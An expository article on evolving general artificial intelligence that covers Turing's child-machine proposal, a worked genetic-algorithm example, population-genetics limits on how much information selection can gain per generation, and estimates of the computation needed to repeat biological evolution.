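# Evolving general artificial intelligence: why selection is slow, and how variation and selection can be targeted

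## Turing's proposal and the parts of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A computer program holds a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, discards the poor ones and makes new candidates by altering or mixing those that remain. Engineers use these methods for timetabling, crew scheduling and structural design. Some researchers have aimed to use them to produce general intelligence in a machine, meaning the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Natural selection has already produced general intelligence once, in humans, with no designer. Researchers still disagree about how much computation a similar process would need, and how much of it a designer could avoid.

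The idea of evolving artificial intelligence is about as old as the electronic computer. The survey *Intelligent Computing* (2022) traces the phrase "genetic or evolutionary search" to the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1948. Two years later, Turing gave the idea its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

### The child machine

In 1950, Turing asked whether a computer could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator would take it for a person. He thought the main obstacle was the labour of programming. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, and estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty programmers would need fifty years even if they never threw anything away, so he wanted a faster method.

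Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth contains little mechanism, like a new notebook with mostly blank pages, so that programmers could easily write something similar. Educating the program, he assumed, would take about as much work as educating a human child. He didn't expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another.

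Turing compared this trial and error to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He gave two reasons to expect this process to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. The experimenter can also choose mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

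Much of the later work on speeding up evolution concerns either selection or mutation. Population geneticists have worked out limits on how much information selection can gain per generation, and programmers now ask large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code) to propose mutations. Turing's argument for chosen mutations depends on the experimenter tracing the cause of a weakness. But he remarks a few pages later that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, which may make causes hard to trace. He thought this ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine that started from a well-tried design, which makes the experimenter's insight most useful early, while the machine is still simple.

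Turing also described a limit on teaching by rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover a poem by guessing, is hit for each wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He proposed adding a separate channel, such as a symbolic language, through which the teacher can give instructions. An evolutionary search that gives each candidate a single score, and no other feedback, has the limit Turing described.

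The other remark defends randomness. Turing imagined looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try the numbers in order from 51 or draw them at random. Random drawing needs no record of past attempts and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. The orderly method is faster in this example, because the only solution is 81, which it reaches on the 31st try, while random drawing needs about 150 tries on average. But Turing's claim was about problems with very many solutions, and he thought the search for satisfactory behaviour was one of them. He added that an orderly search is impossible in evolution, because nothing could keep track of all the genetic combinations already tried.

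### One generation, worked by hand

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies a population of candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. The loop is short enough to work through on paper for a simple problem, such as finding which whole number from 0 to 31 has the largest square. The answer is obvious, but in this example the algorithm receives only a score for each number it tries.

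Candidates must be written in a form that the algorithm can vary. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* also uses the squaring problem and writes numbers in binary, so the string 10010 stands for 18. The string is the genotype, the heritable description that the algorithm varies. The number 18 is the phenotype, the candidate solution that the description produces. Its fitness is its score, here 18² = 324, and an evaluation is one run of one candidate to get its score.

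To initialise the search, draw six strings at random and evaluate them:

| Genotype | Phenotype | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 24 | 576 |
| 10010 | 18 | 324 |
| 01101 | 13 | 169 |
| 01010 | 10 | 100 |
| 00111 | 7 | 49 |
| 00100 | 4 | 16 |

Next comes selection. The simplest rule keeps the best three and drops the others, which leaves 24, 18 and 13 as parents.

Then the algorithm makes new candidates with variation operators. Recombination, also called crossover, mixes two parents. For example, cutting 11000 and 01101 after the second digit and swapping the tails gives the children 11101 (29) and 01000 (8). Mutation changes a single parent, so flipping the third digit of 10010 gives the child 10110 (22). The three children score 841, 64 and 484, and replace the three discarded candidates. After nine evaluations, the population's average fitness has risen from about 206 to about 410, and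 its best from 576 to 841. The child 01000 is worse than both of its parents, which is normal because the cut is made at random.

When the process repeats, the best three are 29, 24 and 22. Crossing 29 (11101) with 22 (10110) after the third digit gives 30 (11110) and 21 (10101). Flipping the last binary digit of 30 gives 31, and a random flip hits that digit one time in five. A crossover with two cuts could have produced 31 directly, by taking the fourth digit from 22 and the rest from 29.

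The fourth digit shows why the algorithm keeps a population. Both 24 and 29 have a 0 there. The 22 has a 1 because it descends from 18, which was never the best candidate. If 18 had dropped out and left 24 and 13 as the only parents, crossover could not have put a 1 there, and the search would have had to wait for a mutation. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, call this premature convergence. The population clusters in a narrow region, so the search loses the advantage of having many candidates but still has to score them.

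How fast that happens depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly reproduction favours the fitter candidates. An older rule gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its fitness. In the table above, candidate 24 would get nearly half the parent slots. Eiben and Schoenauer report that under this rule a single very fit individual can take over a population quickly, even if the designer scales fitness carefully. The most widely used rule when they wrote was the tournament, which draws a few candidates at random and picks the best. Drawing more candidates increases the selection pressure.

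Evolutionary search is unnecessary for numbers up to 31, because 32 evaluations would cover every case. A string of a thousand binary digits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, too many to list. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, evaluations take 99% of the computing in most real-world problems. Evaluating a candidate mind means running it long enough to find out what it can do, and Turing's scheme also requires educating it first.

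### Training by gradients

Most current AI systems, including large language models, are trained differently. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, an engineer chooses a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text, and runs the network on an example. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the arithmetic and computes, in one pass, how much the error would change with a small change in each parameter. These values, one for each parameter, form a vector called the gradient. The training program uses it to shift all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then moves on to the next example. In the squaring problem, if candidates were real numbers instead of strings, the same calculus would give the slope of x² at 18, which is 36. Because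 the slope is positive, increasing x raises x², and the search needs no population. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, attributes the success of deep learning largely to how efficiently backpropagation computes the gradient.

The method needs a slope to follow, and some problems do not have one. *The Basics*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of an employee who gets one bonus at the end of the year and has to work out which of the year's actions made it so small. In such a case, an estimate of the gradient may be mostly noise, and it can be better to compare whole candidates by their total scores instead of using gradients. Network design also lacks a slope, because a network can have twelve layers or thirteen but nothing in between. Backpropagation adjusts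 only the weights within a given design. *TRON* (2026) describes gradients as highly effective for the weights of a fixed network but poorly suited to searching over depth, width and connections, which people then choose by hand.

### The founding lines

Evolutionary algorithms began as several separate projects. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, which mutate real-valued parameters by adding random noise. In their first test, in June 1964, they put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, changed its angles at random and selected for the lowest drag. Rechenberg (2000) recalled that the plate was practically flat within 300 generations, and that a long stall between generations 80 and 180 happened only in the first run. Critics found the flat plate a primitive solution, so the experimenters changed the direction of the air flow and ran the search again.

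*Evolution Strategies* (2002) adds that in the 1964 experiment the random method beat two standard numerical methods, one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that tried to follow a gradient. This result may not carry over to networks trained by backpropagation, which have a formula to differentiate, because the gradient-following method had only noisy drag measurements taken in turbulent air.

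In the United States, Lawrence Fogel had the most direct interest in intelligence. His evolutionary programming mutated finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a fixed set of states, and scored them on how well they predicted a sequence of events. *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* (Fogel, Angeline and Fogel) says that Lawrence Fogel first offered it as an alternative method for generating artificial intelligence. John Holland, also in the United States, developed genetic algorithms, which in their standard form use strings of 0s and 1s and rely on crossover. Around 1990 John Koza promoted genetic programming, where the candidates are computer programs written as trees of expressions.

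The three older groups worked separately for about fifteen years and disagreed over crossover. Holland's followers thought it was essential, while Fogel's school and the early evolution strategists did without it, and some in Fogel's school later claimed that it could do harm. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, the eventual consensus was that the value of crossover depends on the problem, and that it helps when the pieces it swaps are meaningful on their own.

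### What there is to evolve, and how to score it

Anyone using such a search to produce general intelligence has to decide what the genotype describes. *EvoPref* (2026) lists three options for neural networks: the weights, the architecture (the number of units and their connections) and the learning rule, which determines how the weights change with experience. Evolving the weights amounts to evolving a finished mind, whereas evolving an architecture or a learning rule is closer to Turing's child machine, because each candidate still has to learn. Koza's line suggests evolving programs of any kind. The genotype can also describe an electronic circuit, so that the phenotype is a piece of hardware.

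The other decision is the fitness function, which is hard to choose in practice because general intelligence has no agreed definition. The wording at the start of this section adapts Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Changing "greatly exceeds" to "matches or exceeds" sets the bar at human level but leaves open which humans and which domains. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several competing definitions to the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim, but definitions based on psychological testing or on skill at learning new things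 did not. An economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers.

Each of these would make a different fitness function. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the psychological approach, setting the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. By their scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, reached 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Both models are now old. The test is useful for an evolutionary search because it is broad. A population selected for one area will get better at it, but there is no particular reason for it to improve in the other nine, so every candidate would have to be tested in all ten.

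The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This definition fits Turing's plan better than the others do, since Turing's experimenter compares child machines by how well they learn. It also makes evaluation take longer, because each candidate has to be taught before its learning can be scored.

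## How much selection can learn in one generation

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread, can put a number on the slowness that Turing complained of in natural selection.

### A mutant with a 1% advantage

Suppose a population has 10,000 organisms, each with one copy of the genome. In every generation the adults reproduce and die, and the population stays at 10,000. One organism is born with a mutation that gives it 1% more offspring than the others on average. Population geneticists call this advantage the selection coefficient, s, so here s = 0.01.

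Most such mutants disappear. An ordinary organism leaves one offspring on average, but under the usual assumption of a Poisson distribution, 37% leave none. For the mutant the risk is 36%. Its line dies out only if every offspring's line does, so the chance π that it survives satisfies 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π). For a small advantage s, π is close to 2s. A mutant with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of taking over the population, 200 times the 1 in 10,000 chance of a mutation with no effect. The same useful mutation still has to arise about 50 times, on average, before one copy succeeds.

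The successful copy then takes time to spread. If p is the variant's share of the population, the ratio p/(1−p) grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation. As the variant spreads from one organism in N to all but one, this ratio rises from about 1/N to about N, which takes about (2/s) ln N generations. For N = 10,000 and s = 0.01, that is roughly 1,800 generations. The variant's share is below 1% or above 99% for half of this time.

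About 18 million organisms live and die over those generations. A breeder could get an answer sooner by keeping each type in its own pen and counting survivors. If 50% of the animals in one pen survive and 51% in the other, the breeder needs about 39,000 animals of each type to detect the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. (The formula is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.01².) That difference is a 2% relative advantage. Detecting a 1% advantage, 50.5% against 50%, takes four times as many animals, about 157,000 of each type, but the total is still less than a fiftieth of 18 million. The breeder also misses a good variant one time in five, compared with 49 times in 50 for selection.

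Similarly, Ogbunugafor and Mian (2022) treat the Moran model, a standard model of selection and chance in a finite population, as an algorithm for learning which genotype is better, and compare its efficiency with that of a learner that uses Bayesian statistics.

The comparison with the breeder understates selection in one respect, because selection spreads the better variant while testing it and can test other variants at the same time. Much of the dispute described below is about how many variants it can test at once. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant, that no other variant under selection interferes, and that the population is large compared with 1/s. According to *Evolutionary Population Genetics*, selection has almost no effect on a variant whose advantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size (the size of an idealised population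 with the same amount of random fluctuation). For an effective population size of 10,000, this applies to advantages well below 0.01%.

### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Substitution load revisited*. When the better variant has a share p, the (1−p)N organisms without it suffer s(1−p)N more deaths than they would if they had it. These selective deaths raise the variant's share by sp(1−p) in the same generation. Dividing the deaths by the increase in share shows that each small increase dp requires N × dp/p deaths. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives a total of N ln(1/p₀) deaths.

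The total number of selective deaths doesn't depend on the selection coefficient, because a smaller advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer to spread. For a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population size. With two copies of each gene, as in humans, it is typically 18.4 times the population size, and Haldane used 30 to be cautious. He assumed that a species could sustain a selection intensity of about 10% in the long run, so one substitution would take at least 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

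Later geneticists disputed the second half of the argument. Haldane used his 10% to compare the average organism with an ideal one that carried every favourable variant in circulation, and Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970 that such an organism probably doesn't exist. Measured against the best organism likely to be alive, the same 10% allows a substitution about every 20 generations when s = 0.01. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately derived the limit without an ideal organism, using the surplus offspring that selection can remove. If k offspring per adult are available for selection to act on, the minimum gap between substitutions is ln(1/p₀)/ln k generations, or 97 if k is 1.1.

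But k = 1.1 is equivalent to Haldane's 10%, which rested on little data. Matheson and colleagues tested that figure with records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small plant, grown in eight environments. Between 8.5% and 95% of the deaths were selective. The conditions were not natural and plants have far more offspring than mammals, so the results are weak evidence about how fast humans could evolve, but they do show that 10% is not a general limit. Matheson and colleagues also conclude that no general formula for the limit exists once selection acts at more than one stage of life.

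### From deaths to bits

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost as information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and an outcome with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits. Fixing a variant (bringing its share to 100%) that began at 1 in 10,000 is therefore worth log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits. Haldane's 9.2 is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm. In *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), de Vladar and Barton write that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained by fixing the variant. They add that this holds very generally for asexual populations but fails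 when organisms recombine their genes.

If the mutant with a 1% advantage succeeds, it therefore gains 13.3 bits over 1,800 generations, or about 0.007 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that selection had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a simpler limit, first published in 1995, based on family size. If each couple has n offspring and the population stays constant, an average of two survive to breed. Selecting 2 out of n provides log₂(n/2) bits of information, so 16 offspring per couple give 3 bits per generation and 4 give 1 bit. Worden claims that the useful information in a species cannot grow faster than this in the long run, with or without sexual reproduction.

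Worden's limit applies to information expressed in the phenotype, not to the number of DNA letters under selection. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. The limit can fail for a while, for instance if a blind mole's descendants regain eyes because the instructions were still in the genome. Worden concedes that the 1995 proof was not rigorous.

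Many readers outside biology know this limit from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He used the example of 16 children, put mammals at roughly one bit per generation, and derived a limit on the total information selection can maintain. He reasoned that removing a harmful mutation, however mild, takes one death on average, and that copying errors hit each DNA letter about once in 10⁸ copies. One bit of selection per generation could therefore protect only about 10⁸ letters. At two bits per letter, the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

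Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation in which organisms reproduced sexually, each couple had four children, and the better half survived. The results did not match the argument. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the entire genome to be meaningful. In a correction, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept a rate of around one bit per generation as a fair description of what biologists observe. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, which summarizes the discussion, concludes that Worden's result is either wrong or needs an extra assumption.

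Watkins explained the inverse square in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. Watkins imagined a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. A friend outside catches one fly and decodes the message from its genome. The longest message that can get through is the most information selection can maintain in a genome against mutation. If u is the mutation rate per site, the limit without sex is of the order of (log N)/u bits. With sex it rises to about 1/u², provided that the genome is very long and the population is larger than about 1/(4u). At that limit, each site is only slightly more likely to have the favoured letter than the other one, and the message is spread across the whole genome.

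### MacKay's model and Worden's reply

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay worked out how recombination affects the speed of learning. In his model, each organism has a genome of G binary digits, and its fitness is the number of digits that are 1. Couples produce twice as many children as there are parents, and the fitter half of the children survive to breed.

In a population of random genomes, the average fitness is G/2 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √G/2. Fitness is close to normally distributed, and the better half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the whole. Selecting that half therefore raises the average by 0.8 × √G/2, or about 0.4√G. The survivors then mate, and each child takes every digit from one parent or the other at random. Since fitness is a sum, the children's average equals their parents' average. The survivors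 vary less in fitness than the whole generation did, but mixing their genes restores almost all of the variation, so the next round of selection also gains about 0.4√G.

The gain shrinks as more of the digits become 1. If a share p of the digits is 1, the standard deviation is √(Gp(1−p)), and solving the resulting equation gives about 2√G generations for all the digits to reach 1. For a genome of a million digits that is about 2,000 generations, with about 400 digits gained in each of the early ones. If children were copies of single parents, selection would soon use up the differences between them and then have to wait for new mutations, and MacKay found that the gain would be roughly one digit per generation.

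A digit set to 1 isn't quite the same as a bit of information. After the first generation, the probability of a 1 at each site has risen only from 0.5 to 0.5004, and the whole genome contains about half a bit on Watkins's measure. The second generation adds 1.4 bits, and the rate keeps rising. The average over all 2,000 generations is about 500 bits per generation, so MacKay's conclusion also holds on Watkins's measure.

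Worden replied in 2022 that the model has no bearing on any living species because it treats fitness as additive. How well a protein works is not a sum of separate contributions from its DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, and a brain needs its cell types to connect in the right way. Worden therefore thinks fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

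MacKay's derivation still holds if genes multiply fitness instead of adding to it, provided each gene's effect is small, because choosing the better half by a product of positive factors is the same as choosing it by the sum of their logarithms. The objection is stronger when the effect of one change depends heavily on the other changes present, which geneticists call epistasis. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) compares two extremes in a standard model of a genome with 5 million DNA letters. Without epistasis, mutation and selection eventually find the best possible genome, which means correcting about three letters in four. With maximal epistasis, a population that starts from a random genome gets stuck after about 17 useful mutations, when any single-letter change would reduce fitness. By then about one letter in 300,000 has changed,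 and the genome contains almost no information about what the environment requires.

Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One organism in 16 has the right four bits for a stage by chance, and with a 2% advantage this group takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden writes that in MacKay's model the same 40 bits could easily arrive in a single generation, which no plausible mechanism could bring about.

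But MacKay's model doesn't imply that. With a million digits, the chance that 40 particular digits are all correct starts at one in a trillion, and one generation raises it by about 3% of that value. Each digit takes around 2,000 generations to settle, longer than Worden's sense organ takes to evolve. The model is fast because a million digits settle at the same time, whereas Worden's stages happen one after another. If the parts of a design are useful separately, recombination lets them spread in parallel and brings them together. Worden's arithmetic is about right when each part is useful only after the previous one is in place, because the parts then have to spread one at a time.

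### The 2022 bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers both cases. They define information as the difference, in bits, between the probability distribution of outcomes under selection and the distribution when the population evolves by chance alone. A trait that would have come out the same way without selection contributes nothing.

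They also define the cost of selection, C, as a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. Each genotype contributes its share of the population, times its relative fitness w, times log₂ w. If the better half has all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1. This is the one bit that Kimura and Worden arrived at. The bound of Hledík and colleagues is larger:

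information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size and k is the number of parents per offspring that selection acts on, which is one in asexual reproduction and usually two in sexual reproduction. So kN is the number of selected parents in a generation.

How close a population gets to the bound depends on the strength of selection at each site. If only the carrier of a new mutation may reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation, and the population gains log₂ N bits at a cost of log₂ N, or one bit per unit of cost. Selection has determined the parent of all N offspring, but the information gained depends only on which variant became fixed. When selection is weak, chance determines most of the change in the variants' frequencies, and selection shifts only the probability of which one becomes fixed. The population can then gain up to N bits per unit of cost.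 According to Hledík and colleagues, the earlier limits were so much tighter because they came from models that left out chance.

In MacKay's model, selection on each digit is weak. Half the children die in each generation, but this selection is spread over G digits, so each digit has a selection coefficient of only about 1.6/√G, or 0.0016 for a million digits. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each maintained 88 bits of information against mutation, with selection amounting to 0.0012 bits per generation. No site held more than about a tenth of a bit. Fitness in this simulation was a product across sites, rather than a sum as in MacKay's model.

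Real populations may stay far below this bound. Neighbouring genes are usually inherited together, so a good variant often gets stuck next to a bad one. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, found that this interference keeps the rate of adaptive substitution from greatly exceeding one per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination splits about once in a hundred births. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, which would allow some 17 substitutions per generation, still thousands of times more than Haldane's one in 300 generations.

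### Thirty-five kilobytes

These limits lead to very different estimates of how much selection added in making humans. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 7 million years ago, which is 280,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, the human line could have gained 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, about as much as a long magazine article. Other assumptions give other totals:

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
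|---|---|---|
| Haldane's 300 generations per substitution, at 13.3 bits each | 0.04 | 1.5 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit with 16 children per couple | 3 | 105 kilobytes |
| An illustration by Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 21 megabytes |

The last row comes from a hypothetical calculation. With an effective population of 10,000, two parents per child and a cost of 0.03, the bound would allow selection to specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and selection may have changed direction and reversed its earlier effects.

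Worden would say that 35 kilobytes is too much for the brain, because selection must also shape immunity, diet and the rest of the body. As an illustration, Worden allots the nervous system a tenth of a bit per generation, or 3.5 kilobytes in total, and concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. Language would then have to rest mostly on abilities that already existed. MacKay's followers would object that a species that recombines its genes can gain more than one bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues add that information accumulates with the least selection in traits shaped by many genes of small effect, which are common according to genetic surveys of populations.

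MacKay and Hledík and colleagues have the stronger mathematical argument, so the 35 kilobytes cannot serve as an upper limit. The figure may still be a reasonable guess at what happened if most of the changes that mattered for the brain depended on one another, but no one has measured that dependence. Either way, the figure counts only what was added to an ancestor that already had an ape's brain.

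### The evaluation budget

An evolutionary algorithm avoids some of these limits. A programmer can keep only the best of a thousand candidates without risking extinction, and can copy a proven improvement to the entire population at once instead of waiting 1,800 generations for it to spread. If the score is noisy, the programmer can test each candidate repeatedly, though telling a 51% success rate from a 50% one will still take tens of thousands of runs.

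Hledík and colleagues point out that population size is the natural measure of the computation a genetic algorithm uses, since each member needs a fitness score, and that the maximum rate of learning is proportional to population size. Doubling the population doubles the number of fitness evaluations per generation and at best doubles the information gained.

Strong selection also gains less information per evaluation. Picking the better of two candidates gives one bit, or half a bit per evaluation. Picking the best of 1,000 gives about 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per evaluation. Hledík and colleagues add that selection beyond a certain strength speeds up progress in the first generations but reduces the long-term gain, because the population loses its diversity.

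Recombination's gains look less impressive when counted per evaluation. In MacKay's model, weak selection on each digit outweighs chance only if the population is larger than about √G. For G = 1 million digits, that means at least 1,000 parents and 2,000 children to score in each generation. Over 2,000 generations, this takes 4 million evaluations, or about four for every digit learned. Gaining 400 digits in a generation takes thousands of evaluations, and a method that only compares candidates can get at most one bit from comparing two of them.

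Four evaluations per digit is still efficient, but that rate depends on the encoding, because the model assumes that each digit has a small effect independent of the others. Watkins suggests that genetic algorithms may hold the most information when genomes are so long that mutation keeps the population from converging, which also requires a design spread over many sites that each have a weak effect. Ordinary computer code doesn't meet this requirement, because a single wrong character can stop a program from running. A population of such programs is closer to Peck and Waxman's other extreme, where the search stops after 17 improvements no matter how many evaluations remain.

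## What it would cost to repeat biological evolution

The guess of 35 kilobytes starts from an ape's brain, and nobody has one in software. A programmer who wants to repeat evolution has to start much earlier, with the simplest nervous systems, and run every candidate brain on a computer. Several researchers have estimated how much computing that would take.

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that intelligence is like flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought that animals that had evolved intelligence showed that thinking machines were possible too. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical, non-miraculous process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

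This leaves open how people would do it, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out. If evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't too difficult, one still needs a separate reason to trust engineers with problems of that difficulty. They therefore also consider a version about evolutionary algorithms, which has three premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
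- This was not hard for evolution, so it didn't take extraordinary luck.
- Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to humans.

If all three hold, people will soon be able to evolve human-level intelligence on a computer. Nobody in this debate disputes that humans evolved, so the argument depends on how much computing and luck are needed.

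### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They leave out the world's roughly 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells because an engineer whose computers run on electricity doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They count neurons instead of animals because evaluating a candidate means running its brain.

Insects account for most of the total neuron count. If each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to include birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans add little, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

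The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million, and more detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that lump groups of neurons together need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies all of these figures by 10⁹.

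Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the run would need a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The high end follows from their figures, since 10²⁵ neurons × 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10⁹ is about 10⁴⁴. But their least demanding neuron takes 1 FLOP/s, which gives a low end of 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴, not 10³¹. A total of 10³¹ would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. The range should probably be 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

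When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s. They thought even that would not be enough, and the corrected low end of the estimate is a thousand times higher.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which forecasts when AI would have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It uses several biological quantities, called anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train such a system. The evolution anchor is the largest, and it is measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second.

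Cotra estimates that the first neurons evolved about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumes that the average ancestor since then was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. She also assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range from Shulman and Bostrom is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's figure is close to the low end, but only because the two estimates use different assumptions. Cotra assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, or about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If all of Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons ran at that rate, evolution would have taken about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Most of the difference between this total and Cotra's figure comes from insects, which Cotra's worm-based figure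 leaves out.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check the figure using energy. They started from Ege Erdil's estimate of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which converts the energy that the Earth gets from the Sun into computation at the theoretical minimum energy per operation. Living things are far less efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They propose the second figure as an upper bound. That seems too confident, because about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a device as efficient as the brain could turn 10¹⁶ seconds of it into roughly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their totals must therefore count only about a millionth of the sunlight, and they are upper bounds only if that share is right.

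### Worlds for the animals

These neuron counts all leave out the environment. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons fire in response to stimuli, so a simulation has to compute the stimuli too. Even a program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board.

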